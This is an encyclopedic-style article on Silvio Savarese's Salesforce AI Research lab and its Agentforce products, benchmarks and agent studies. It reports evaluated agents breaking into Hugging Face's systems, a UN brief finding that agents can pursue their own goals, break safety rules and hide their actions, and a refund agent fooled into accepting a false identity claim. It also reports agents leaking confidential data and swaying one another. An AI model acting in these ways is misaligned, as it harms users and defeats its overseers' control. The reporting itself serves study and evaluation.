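# Silvio Savarese, Salesforce AI Research and Agentforce

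## Savarese's post and the lab's research agenda

Silvio Savarese is a computer scientist who has led Salesforce AI Research, the laboratory of the American business-software company Salesforce, as chief scientist since April 2021. His earlier research was in robotics and computer vision, which enables software to interpret images. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from the California Institute of Technology, spent five years at the University of Michigan, and moved to Stanford in 2013, according to *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, a profile from Sea, the Singapore internet company whose board he joined in August 2024. He had tenure at Stanford from 2017 until he left for Salesforce, and he remains an adjunct professor there. *Time* magazine put him on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. According to his Salesforce biography, he designed adventure video games with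 his father before he focused on research.

Savarese's lab publishes research on AI agents, and Salesforce builds part of it into Agentforce, the platform its customers use to create and run their own agents.

### Agents, and the products around them

Salesforce's main business is customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep their customer records, sales and service cases. Its earlier brand for AI features in that software was Einstein, and the assistant Einstein Copilot evolved into Agentforce. Agentforce is built on a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, and which developers can set up to call software tools. An agent is software in which an LLM chooses and carries out the steps of a task. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) makes the usual contrast between an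 agent and a chatbot, which waits for a question or an instruction.

Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop to exchange her boots for the next size up. A chatbot can explain the exchange policy, while an agent finds her order in the CRM, checks the delivery date against the policy, looks for the larger size in stock, creates a return label, places the new order and replies to her. If the boots were a final sale, the agent should pass her to a member of staff. The LLM chooses each step, so the agent can handle unscripted requests, but it can also pick the wrong order or skip the policy check.

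In October 2025, Salesforce added the word Agentforce to the names of about two dozen products. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*, reports that the company removed it from some of the biggest in September 2026, so that Agentforce Sales became Sales Cloud again. Salesforce kept the agents themselves, and that same month it unveiled AIForce, which Millward (2026), in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*, describes as a live interface layer connecting a company's data and workflows to AI tools. By 10 October, Salesforce had renamed AIForce to SIForce. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump’s push*, chief executive Marc Benioff was following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

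### What the chief scientist runs

According to Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI*, Savarese shapes the company's scientific direction and long-term AI strategy and leads its research organisation, which works on enterprise intelligence, trust, developer productivity and operational efficiency. Three people make up the operational leadership under him. Itai Asseo leads incubation (trying out early ideas) and brand strategy, Audrey Cook runs research operations and is chief of staff, and Sridhar Raghavan heads product management. These are roles one would expect in a lab that works close to the market. Savarese's Salesforce biography says the team focuses on technological shifts that will affect businesses in the next 6 to 18 months, which is a short horizon for research.

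Savarese's post does not include running Agentforce, which has had its own head. Different executives are therefore responsible for the lab's findings and for what the product does for customers. Salesforce Ben, a site that covers the company, reported the Agentforce head's departure.

Caiming Xiong, who was senior vice president of AI research, is missing from Salesforce's leadership list. Labindex, a third-party index of AI laboratories, records that he left in early 2026. The Chinese-language aggregator traeai, in an entry titled *Caiming Xiong* and dated 13 May 2026, names him among the eight founders of the startup Recursive Superintelligence. Together, these sources make his departure very likely, but only labindex dates it to early 2026, and Salesforce's list gives neither a date nor a reason.

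### Enterprise General Intelligence

Savarese calls the lab's goal Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI). In an article for Salesforce, he defines it as AI agents built for business and optimised for both capability and consistency. Capability means that an agent understands a company's data, reasons through complicated tasks and adapts, building on what it has already learned. Consistency means that it does this reliably, in complex situations and inside the systems the company already uses. An agent can be strong in one and weak in the other. The shoe shop's agent is capable if it can handle an exchange, and consistent if it handles the thousandth exchange as well as the first.

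The second axis matters so much to a business because an agent that is nearly perfect at each step can still often fail the whole task. The exchange took six steps. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole exchange correctly with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Roughly one customer in nine therefore gets a wrong result, and longer tasks fail more often.

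Savarese's article does not quantify either axis. It does not specify how consistent an agent must be, or on which tasks, to count as EGI, so the term describes a direction for research more than a target anyone could check. The article also describes EGI as delivering outcomes without human intervention. At a press conference that VentureBeat covered, Savarese described the human role differently: "It's not about replacing humans. It's about being in charge." Perhaps he means that people set the limits and agents work within them, but the definition does not require that.

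Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with at least human ability across nearly all intellectual work. EGI requires less breadth, since an agent that handles refunds doesn't need to write poetry, but it puts far more weight on dependability. Savarese told the same press conference that businesses were not waiting for AGI's "distant, illusory future". A Salesforce careers page describes AGI as "an all-knowing, collective genius that surpasses human abilities in every dimension", which makes EGI look practical by contrast. EGI differs less from more modest definitions of AGI, which require human-level work across most jobs, and the difference is mostly one of emphasis. Salesforce has also used grander language for its own work. Benioff announced SIForce with the words "The era of Super Intelligence is here."

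The case for a separate axis of consistency rests on what Savarese calls jagged intelligence, a phrase from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for AI that does hard tasks well but fails at some easy ones. Savarese argues that LLMs keep breaking records on difficult benchmarks yet still struggle with simpler tasks that people handle easily. This matters to a business because its easy tasks are the ones it performs thousands of times a day. The lab released SIMPLE, a public set of 225 straightforward reasoning questions, to measure the problem. Shelby Heinecke, a research manager there, told reporters, "how can we work on something without measuring it first?" The lab also built simulated CRM work, first in CRMArena and later in CRMArena-Pro, for tests closer to an office job.

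Savarese uses "jagged" both for models that fail at easy tasks and for models that give inconsistent results on the same task. A model that always miscounts the days between two dates has only the first fault. Testers can find it with a set of easy questions, and an engineer can then hand that step to a calculator. A model that miscounts one time in fifty is harder to catch, because the error shows up only when testers run the same task repeatedly.

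### From models to five themes

The work labindex highlights from Savarese's first years at the lab is a series of models, each for a different kind of data, with no obvious focus on consistency. CodeGen (2022) wrote computer code, BLIP-2 (2023) linked images to language, ProGen (2023) generated proteins, and Moirai (2024) forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements such as weekly sales. These were general contributions to machine learning, and little in them was specific to a sales department.

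The emphasis then moved to what companies build around a model. "The whole company is moving away from being obsessed with models," Savarese said in an interview for Computer Weekly's *Salesforce shifts focus from AI models to agentic AI*. He argued that the value for a business lies in the agent on top. The lab made the same argument when it announced AI Foundry, a programme for moving research into products. Deccan Herald's *Salesforce AI Research launches AI Foundry to boost product innovation* (2026) dates the launch to March 2026. Salesforce said in the announcement that the hardest problems in business AI are at "the system level", such as getting agents to communicate across company boundaries without compromising security.

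Salesforce's *Advancing enterprise AI* now groups the work under five themes:

- **Simulation environments:** artificial workplaces, such as Salesforce's eVerse, in which researchers test and train agents on thousands of scenarios before deployment.
- **Ambient intelligence:** systems that follow what is going on around them and offer help before anyone asks.
- **Operational intelligence:** AI analysis and decisions built directly into a company's workflows and infrastructure.
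- **Multi-agent ecosystems:** agents that coordinate, negotiate and collaborate with one another.
- **Self-evolving agents:** agents that use experience to refine their own objectives, strategies and use of tools.

Of the five, simulation serves consistency most directly, because it lets a company see an agent fail without harming customers. Self-evolving agents work against consistency, because test results apply to the agent as it was tested, and an agent that has since revised its own strategy is to some extent a different agent. A company that wanted both consistency and self-evolving agents would have to keep retesting them.

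The lab's most recent work is on multi-agent systems. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shopper who asks a personal assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000. The assistant then contacts three dealerships and talks to their sales agents. The lab has also published results that count against some multi-agent designs. Salesforce (2026) lists a paper by Prathyusha Jwalapuram and colleagues among its papers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December. In that study, systems that automatically divide a task among several agents cost up to ten times as much to run as a simple single agent and did no better. On a synthetic test that did require dividing the work, hand-designed systems were nearly perfect, while the automatic ones consistently failed to keep separate information apart.

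The lab still works on models, too. Savarese's latest articles for Salesforce include one on a voice model, Launa-Omni, and another on why the company post-trained its own reasoning model, which means giving an existing model further training. The lab's forecasting research also continues. In *Introducing GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) released an open test of how well time-series models use contextual information alongside the numbers they forecast. So the turn to agents looks more like a change in priorities than a break with the lab's earlier work.

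### Publications and authorship

Savarese has published more than 350 articles by his own count, and in 2020 he was programme chair of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The total is little help in judging how much he contributed to each article. By custom in machine learning, the first author has done most of the work and the last leads the group, but authors do not always follow this order. An author listed in the middle may have contributed almost anything, from a central idea to comments on a draft.

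Savarese is last of four authors on the recent post by Venkit and colleagues, a position that by custom would make him the senior figure. On the recent post by Liu and colleagues he is third of five, and Junnan Li, a research director at the lab, is last. Savarese's name on a post shows that he shares public responsibility for the work and that it belongs to a programme he directs, but it would take a statement of each author's contribution to show whether he designed or ran the experiment. The lab also publishes work without his name, such as the NeurIPS paper on automatic multi-agent systems, which has ten authors. It is fairest to credit a finding to the team, especially the first authors, and the choice of agenda to Savarese.

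### The UN panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Savarese to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts who assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had answered an open call, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40, weighing expertise, geography and gender, with no more than two from any one nationality. Savarese is on the list for Italy.

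The Assembly approved the list as a whole by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, for a term that ends in February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States objected to the panel itself, not to any one member, and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

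Members serve in a personal capacity, so Savarese does not represent Salesforce on the panel, and they must disclose financial and professional interests that could create a conflict. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* also lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Whether disclosure is enough is disputed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, objected that the panel's first report left open how its independence "is understood, secured and demonstrated". The question matters for Savarese in particular because the panel now assesses AI agents, which Salesforce sells.

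The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published that first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the summary on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. A brief on agents followed on 21 September, after agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that the way developers now train agents can produce ones that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they are aware of and hide what they have done. An agent that adjusts how it handles boot exchanges is far from doing this, but the lab itself says that self-evolving agents "refine their own objectives", and the brief gives reasons to ask who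 checks the refinements.

Another brief in the UN Innovation Network's library, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. The panel issues these documents collectively, so they don't show what Savarese himself argued for. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

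## How research becomes part of Agentforce

The lab's main contribution to Agentforce is the Atlas Reasoning Engine, the component that plans an agent's steps, picks actions and checks results. Nyberg and Mui write in *Inside the Brain of Agentforce* that Salesforce AI Research incubated the engine and that the company first deployed it to five large clients in high-security industries. The route from lab to product is harder to trace for the xLAM models and the eVerse simulator.

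### From Einstein Copilot to Atlas

Einstein Copilot used chain-of-thought planning. The LLM wrote out the steps for a task, and the software then carried them out one by one. Salesforce tested this with thousands of its own salespeople. Gupta explains in *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce* that Copilot could not ask the user to correct a wrong plan, and that users could not add useful information as the conversation went on.

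Suppose the shoe shop's customer bought two pairs of boots last month. A Copilot-style plan starts with "find the order", gets two results and has no step for choosing between them. Atlas works in a loop instead. Salesforce describes it as a "ReAct-style planner", after a technique that researchers at Princeton and Google introduced in 2022. The LLM reasons about what it needs, acts by calling a tool, observes the result and reasons again. When it finds two orders, it can ask the customer which pair she means. The loop needs more calls to the LLM, each of which takes time and can introduce a mistake.

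Nyberg and Mui divide an agent into state, flow and side effects. State is its memory, which here holds the customer's past orders and the fact that she means the brown pair. Flow is the logic that picks the next step, so the agent checks the exchange policy before it looks for stock. Side effects are the changes it makes outside the conversation, such as placing the new order or escalating the case to an employee. A mistaken side effect can send the customer the wrong boots, while an error in memory may only lead to a confusing reply.

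The shop shapes this behaviour through five settings. The agent's role is to handle exchanges, and its data are the order records and the written policy. Its actions include looking up an order and creating a return label. A guardrail forbids exchanges of final-sale items. Its channel is where it works, such as the chat window on the shop's website. Engineers on the Atlas team put settings like these in a configuration file so they didn't have to write new code for each behaviour.

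Nyberg and Mui report that in early customer-service pilots, Atlas doubled the relevance of responses and raised end-to-end accuracy by 33%, compared with competitors' products and systems that customers had built themselves. They do not name the competitors, give the number of requests, or explain who judged relevance and how. It is also unclear whether the 33% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 60%, the first would give 80% and the second 93%. One client, a large travel and entertainment company, nearly doubled its relevance scores with Atlas, but its old system had been struggling with relevance, which made it a weak baseline.

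Neither article cites a research paper on Atlas, so the evidence that it came from the lab is the company's own account. That account is believable because Phil Mui was the lab's head of products and architecture when Atlas was new, and by October 2025 he was running software engineering for Agentforce.

### Agent Graph and deterministic control

The loop lets an agent adapt, but it can't guarantee that the agent follows a rule. Salesforce argues that an agent with careful prompts will obey its instructions 95% of the time, and that a 5% failure rate on something like order returns is unacceptable to most companies. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui gives an example from early 2025. An engineer was testing a refund agent that ran on one of the most capable LLMs on the market. When the engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", the agent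 accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund.

Agents can also lose track of a task when the user changes the subject. Mui's *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, published in October 2025, gives the example of a home builder's agent helping a visitor fill in an enquiry form. If the visitor asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may never return to the form. Mui describes such "drop-off" as a common problem among customers with complex deployments.

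Agent Graph, which Salesforce announced that month, deals with both problems by moving part of the control out of the LLM. A developer draws the business process as a graph, in which each node is a task and each edge is a permitted move to another task. The software records the goal, the conversation so far and the current node, so the agent can answer the question about Austin and return to the form. Some edges have gates. In the refund process, the agent reaches the authorisation node only after a verification function returns "success". This control is deterministic, meaning the step happens the same way every time, whatever the LLM produces and however the customer words the request.

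The LLM still works freely inside a node. Mui advises asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Checking a customer's identity can tolerate none, while asking politely for an order number can tolerate a lot. Developers write the graph in a language called Agent Script. Salesforce explains that the instructions on a node trigger the call to the LLM. Anyone reading the script can therefore see where the LLM is called. A compiler processes the script, and Agent Graph and Atlas run it.

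The six-step boot exchange shows roughly how much this can help. If fixed rules take over the policy check and the stock look-up and never fail, only the other four steps can go wrong, and each has a 98% chance of going right. The success rate then rises from about 89% to 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so one customer in thirteen gets a wrong result instead of one in nine. The agent also needs to get better at those four steps. A gate works only as well as the function behind it, and someone has to foresee that the process needs one. Mui warns that rigid rule trees break when a customer phrases something unexpectedly.

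He presents Agent Graph as an evolution of Atlas, but not all of it came from the lab. Salesforce also brought in engineers by acquiring three companies, DAGWorks, Watto and Truva. Mui reports "significant improvements" in case resolution and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's own help site, but gives no figures. Comparing the same agent with and without the graph would be much more informative.

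### xLAM and xGen-Sales

An agent acts by calling functions. The LLM writes the name of a software function and the values to give it, such as "find order" and the customer's email address, and ordinary software runs the call. A large action model is a language model trained mainly to get such calls right. Salesforce announced two products of this work in 2024: xLAM, a family of large action models, and xGen-Sales, a proprietary model for sales tasks such as summarising calls and tracking deals.

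A training example for function calling pairs a request and a list of available functions with the correct call. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) point out in *xLAM* that good examples were scarce. The lab therefore generated its own with a pipeline named APIGen. The first xLAM models relied on the user's request to contain everything the agent needed, but real requests often leave something out. For example, "I need help with a refund" doesn't include an order number.

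For the second generation, in 2025, the lab built a pipeline called APIGen-MT. It first writes a blueprint for a task, including the correct sequence of actions, and LLM reviewers check it. Then it simulates a conversation between a customer and an agent that follows the blueprint, including the questions, function calls and answers. A model trained on thousands of these conversations learns when to ask the customer a question and when to call a function.

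The first xLAM family ranged from 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a combination of eight 22-billion-parameter networks, and the second from 1 billion to 70 billion. Zhang and colleagues reported first place on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking, ahead of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Those rivals are now several generations old, so the ranking is of historical interest, but it showed that a specialised open model could beat much larger general ones at function calling.

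Salesforce has made conflicting statements about whether xLAM runs in Agentforce. In the 2024 announcement, it restricted the public xLAM models to non-commercial use and said that "a significantly more advanced, proprietary version is powering Agentforce". It said only that xGen-Sales had finished a pilot and would be generally available soon. A year later, Salesforce's *xLAM Enters Its Next Era* described the new xLAM as "currently a research effort" and said the lab was still building stronger versions for products.

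In *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models*, published in July 2026, Salesforce wrote that eighteen months earlier Agentforce "ran entirely on a single rented model". This is harder to reconcile with the first announcement, because it refers to around January 2025, a few months after Salesforce had said that its own xLAM was powering the product. The article's table of in-house models in Agentforce lists neither xLAM nor xGen-Sales, and a frontier model still handles the core reasoning. "Entirely" may be loose wording, and a proprietary xLAM could have done some smaller job. But the later evidence suggests that xLAM never did the main reasoning in Agentforce, and nothing after 2024 confirms that xGen-Sales went into general use there.

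The small models that do run in Agentforce have other origins. According to Pentyala and Zhu in *Solving Real-Time AI Classification for Agentforce*, an Agentforce data science team built HyperClassifier, which reads each request and sends it to the right part of the agent. The team trained an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters to answer with a single token (the smallest unit of text an LLM produces) that stands for a topic. Salesforce says this takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model, and that the tendency to wander off topic in long conversations fell from about 20% to 10%.

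### eVerse

The lab unveiled a simulation environment called eVerse in October 2025. Its clearest use since then has been in testing a product. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* describes a cycle of three stages, "Synthesize, Measure, and Train". Researchers first generate an artificial company with invented customers, records and workflows, partly using tools from CRMArena-Pro, the lab's test of agents on simulated office work. They then run an agent through many scenarios and score it. Finally, they retrain it by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Human experts help judge what counts as good.

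The cycle works only if the artificial company resembles a real one. Salesforce says 90% of domain experts rated its synthetic data realistic or very realistic. But Jason Wu, who led the work on CRMArena-Pro, told VentureBeat that carelessly generated data can lead to "misleading or over optimistic results" about how an agent will perform in practice.

Before Agentforce Voice went on sale, Salesforce tested it on thousands of simulated phone calls with background noise, strong accents and bad connections. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, confirmed this in the company's announcement, so the lab is not the only source for the claim. Salesforce did not publish how many errors the calls exposed or how many remained at launch. Outside suppliers provide the product's speech technology, with Deepgram turning speech into text and ElevenLabs turning text into speech. Salesforce's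 July 2026 list of Agentforce Voice components did not include Launa-Omni, the voice model Savarese has written about.

The second documented use is a pilot with UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, in which clinical experts helped train agents that answer billing questions. Salesforce says industry data show that agents can fully handle only 60–70% of enquiries to healthcare contact centres, partly because much of the staff's knowledge isn't written down. With eVerse, coverage reached "up to 88%" in preliminary evaluations. Coverage appears to mean the share of enquiries an agent can take on, which may differ from the share it answers correctly. The useful comparison would also be with the same agents before their training, but the 60–70% figure is for the industry as a whole.

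Salesforce gives another figure of 88% for eVerse, this time for the success rate on enterprise tasks, which rose from 19%. It calls this "69% better", though the rise is 69 percentage points and the success rate more than quadrupled. The company does not explain whether the two figures come from related tests. The gain is very large if it holds on tasks the agent has not practised, but some of it may disappear when real customers call if the test scenarios were much like the agent's training.

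### AI Foundry

In AI Foundry, which Salesforce launched in March 2026, researchers work with selected customers and academics on a business problem, test prototypes in rapid rounds, and pass what works to the product teams. The lab has also developed agent cards, which help a company check whether another company's agent is legitimate and what it is for. ITPro's *Salesforce ramps up agentic AI research with new foundry project* likens them to business cards.

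Salesforce was already doing at least some of this. It had forward-deployed engineers, who work inside large customers' businesses and bring ideas back for the product, and its researchers and product teams had worked together before. One result of that collaboration was Account Matching, which recognises that "The Example Company, Inc." and "Example Co." are the same customer. VentureBeat reported that it matched 95% of accounts at one large cloud provider and saved sellers 30 minutes for each connection.

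The launch announcement gives the sceptics some support. In it, Salesforce credits AI Foundry with developing eVerse, which the lab had unveiled five months earlier, and cites the UCSF Health pilot, which was already under way. A formal programme could still help if it gives researchers steady access to customers' problems. Salesforce promised to move faster than "the traditional product cycle" but didn't say how long either process takes, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it has kept that promise.

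### Koa

The best-documented link between research and product is a newer reasoning model, Koa, which Salesforce launched in September 2026. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) describes the version that the company deploys. Its authors come from both Agentforce and the lab, and include Savarese and Mui. One of the six first authors, Akshara Prabhakar, had worked on multi-turn training data for xLAM, though the paper cites xLAM only as related work.

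Koa starts from Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters that anyone can download and adapt. The team took Agent Script files, the same kind that configure a customer's agent, and turned them into simulated tasks. A smaller model plays the customer, imitates the software tools and judges the result. The judge splits each task into sub-questions, and Koa's reward is the share it resolves, so resolving three out of four earns 0.75. If Koa makes the same tool call twice in a row, the reward is zero. An answer that depends on a customer's data counts only if Koa got it from a successful tool call, so a lucky guess should earn nothing. Koa makes several attempts at each task, and the training favours those that score above the others. Koa is trained on the judge's scores even when they are wrong, which is a weakness of this design.

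Chen and colleagues tested Koa on 97 simulated tasks, and counted a task as a success only if every check passed. These are the percentages of tasks each model completed:

| Model | All tasks | Store manager | Customer service | Field service | Marketing | Sales development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koa | 87 | 86 | 77 | 91 | 90 | 84 |
| Nemotron before Salesforce's training | 79 | 76 | 77 | 74 | 86 | 84 |
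| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 67 | 77 | 83 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 81 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 100 |

The training helped most in field service and store management, and did not help in customer service or sales development. Koa beat GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, by four or five tasks overall, which could easily be chance. Koa still comes close to GPT-5.5 while running on Salesforce's own infrastructure, which matters because Salesforce has been renting its main model.

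Salesforce went further in its launch publicity, saying that Koa matched or exceeded leading models on CRM tasks with three times fewer errors, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*. Goldstuck (2026), in *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM know-how into Koa*, gave scores from the technical paper that show no such gap. On Salesforce's CRM Bench, Koa scored 0.86, against 0.81 for GPT-4.1, 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for GPT-5.5. The claim may refer to one kind of error, such as invented tool calls, which Koa avoided better than any other model on a separate internal test.

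At launch, Salesforce was using Koa internally and starting pilots with six customers, including Formula 1 and UChicago Medicine. It expected to make Koa generally available in the United States in winter 2026, according to *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia's Nemotron* (Nordqvist, 2026). Nordqvist also notes that the error claim rests on Salesforce's own benchmark, and that customers will have to judge Koa on their own data and workflows.

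## What the lab's experiments found about agents

CRMArena-Pro, the lab's fullest public test of agents, dates from May 2025, well before Koa, and covers other companies' models. Savarese is one of its nine authors. The best agent completed a little over half of the work when it had all the information it needed, and about a third when it had to ask for some of it. The lab has since studied how agents influence and bargain with one another, in simulations less like real business.

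### How CRMArena-Pro works

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the records of two invented companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. The team generated the records with help from GPT-4o, 29,101 for the first company and 54,569 for the second, and loaded them into a working Salesforce system. The 19 tasks cover sales, customer service and price quotes, with 100 queries per task for each company. Another 480 queries test whether agents protect confidential information, for a total of 4,280.

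In one task, a customer can't open the online training modules for a product named VerifySim Elite, and the agent must choose an employee to handle the case. Under the company's policy, the case goes to whoever has closed the most cases about the most similar issue. Ties go to the employee with the most experience with the product, then to the one with the lightest workload. The agent searches the records and replies with an employee's ID, and only the exact ID earns credit. Some other tasks need a written answer, which the team scored by how many words it shared with a reference answer.

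The agents worked in the same kind of ReAct loop as Atlas, with two tools for searching the database. Neither tool can change a record, so the test can't detect mistaken actions such as sending a customer the wrong boots. It also measures models in a simple loop, without Agentforce's gates and fixed rules.

To check how realistic the set-up was, Huang and colleagues recruited ten professionals who used Salesforce several times a day for each company. The participants spent 45 minutes on sample tasks and then rated the system and its data. For the business company, 66.7% of the ratings were "realistic" or better, and for the consumer company 62.3% were. The paper calls these figures shares of experts, but any share of ten people would be a multiple of 10%. The ratings are decent support for the realism of the invented data, though about a third were less favourable.

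### The fall from 58% to 35%

In a single-turn task, the request contains everything the agent needs. In a multi-turn task, an LLM plays the user and gives out the information bit by bit, so the agent has to ask questions. Huang and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in success from about 58% to 35%. Both figures are the best model's scores, but the 58% is for the consumer company and the 35% for the business company. These are the matched scores, in per cent, for five of the nine models:

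| Model | Business, single-turn | Business, multi-turn | Consumer, single-turn | Consumer, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9 | 30.1 | 46.7 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 23.7 | 37.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 18.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score falls by 19 percentage points at the business company and 28 at the consumer company. The overall scores average four groups of tasks, so the two routing tasks count as much as the eight database tasks. If all 19 tasks counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would fall from about 51% to 33% at the business company and from about 55% to 30% at the consumer company.

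Routing scores fall the most. At the consumer company, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score drops from 90% to 40%. The test's design may explain part of the drop. In the single-turn version, the routing policy comes with the request, but in the multi-turn version only the simulated user has it, and the agent must ask for it. A real company would normally write such a policy into the agent's instructions, as the shoe shop did with its exchange policy, so the agent wouldn't need to ask.

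Real users leave things out, and these agents were poor at finding out what was missing. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations and found that in nine of them the agent never collected all the information it needed. The simulated user was at fault in only one. Models that asked more questions tended to score higher.

All nine models are now old, and the newest date from spring 2025. GPT-5.5's high score in the Koa paper suggests that current models are much better at this kind of work. But that paper used different tasks, so we can't tell from the score how far the gap between single-turn and multi-turn work has closed.

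### Confidentiality

The 480 confidentiality queries ask for things an agent should not reveal to a customer, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or the company's criteria for judging a sales lead. The agent should refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether it did. In single-turn tests at the business company, no model refused more than 2.1% of the requests. An agent that searched and found nothing also failed unless it clearly refused, so not every failure was a leak.

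Huang and colleagues then added instructions to decline such requests. GPT-4o's refusals rose from 0% to 34.2%, while its success on two customer-facing tasks fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, and its success fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

This trade-off, which the paper describes as clear, did not appear for every model. GPT-4o mini reached the highest refusal rate, 62.9%, and its success rate stayed at 8.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on the tasks with the new instructions, though Llama 4 Maverick still refused only 1.7% of the requests. GPT-4o's loss is small, equivalent to about five of the 200 questions in the two tasks, and could be due to chance.

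The low refusal rates are the more serious finding. Even with explicit instructions, the model that refused most often failed to refuse more than a third of the requests, and the instructions generally worked less well in longer conversations. Deterministic control would be safer than a prompt, because an agent without access to other customers' records can't reveal them, however the request is worded.

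### Persuasion in a network

Venkit and colleagues summarised three studies of agent-to-agent interaction on 4 December 2026 and warned that agents trained to be agreeable can give away too much when they meet agents with different interests. The three papers give this warning some support, but with more exceptions than the summary mentions.

For *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce ran 4,400 simulations of small social networks. They took the follower links from five Twitter networks, with 18 to 42 accounts each, and replaced every account with an LLM agent. One agent, the persuader, argued for a policy statement over ten rounds, while the others read their feeds and could post, comment, like or repost. In half the runs, a second persuader argued the opposite. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1,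 Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

After each round, the researchers asked every agent a question with seven possible answers, from disagreement to agreement, and recorded the probability the model gave to each. They averaged the answers, weighted by these probabilities, and rescaled the result to give a stance between 0 and 1. An agent that splits its probability evenly between the fifth and sixth answers has a stance of 0.75.

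With one persuader, 69–83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, but only 22–52% did in the densest network. Venkit and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that a single persuader "shifted entire networks". All 4,400 runs included a persuader, so some of the movement may have had another cause. But the agents generally moved away from the opinion the model gave without any discussion, which suggests that the persuader had an effect.

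Venkit and colleagues also say that persuaded agents spread the argument on their own. The evidence that this affects other agents comes from the runs with two persuaders, where seeing an argument passed on by another agent was associated with a small shift in stance. With one persuader, the association was close to zero, and slightly negative for three of the four models.

When two persuaders competed, the agents' average stance stayed closer to the model's original opinion. For GPT-4o, 57.8% of agents started neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. Venkit and colleagues call this polarisation, but an agent that keeps swinging between two positions seems undecided. The researchers also used different formulas to set starting stances in the one-persuader and two-persuader runs, so part of the increase may reflect more agents starting neutral.

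Agents rarely said that they had changed position. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal, and 12.4% showed some softening. Someone who read only the messages would have missed many of the shifts.

The simulated agents discussed public policy and had no tools, no money to spend and no customer to represent, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would behave in procurement or sales. Results with newer models vary widely. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 strongly swayed the smaller Gemma 4 in one experiment and had the opposite effect in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change its position at all when Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 tried to persuade it.

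### Images against text

In *MMPersuade*, Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether pictures make a pitch more persuasive to models that can interpret images. They wrote 450 scenarios, divided equally among commerce, opinions and behaviour in areas such as health and politics, and misinformation. Each pitch came as text alone, with a description of a picture, or with the picture itself. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Gemini 2.5 models and two Llama 4 models. The persuader drew its messages from a prepared set and did not adapt to replies, which makes the comparison cleaner but the persuader less like a real sales agent.

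In the commercial scenarios, GPT-4o rated the target's agreement from 1 to 5 after each turn, and a 4 counted as convinced. One version of the main measure divides the agreement rating by five, then by the turn number. A model that reaches 4 on the second turn scores 0.8/2, or 0.4, and one that reaches it on the fourth scores 0.2. Descriptions raised the scores in the commercial and opinion scenarios, and pictures raised them further. The GPT models were the easiest to persuade and the Gemini models the hardest.

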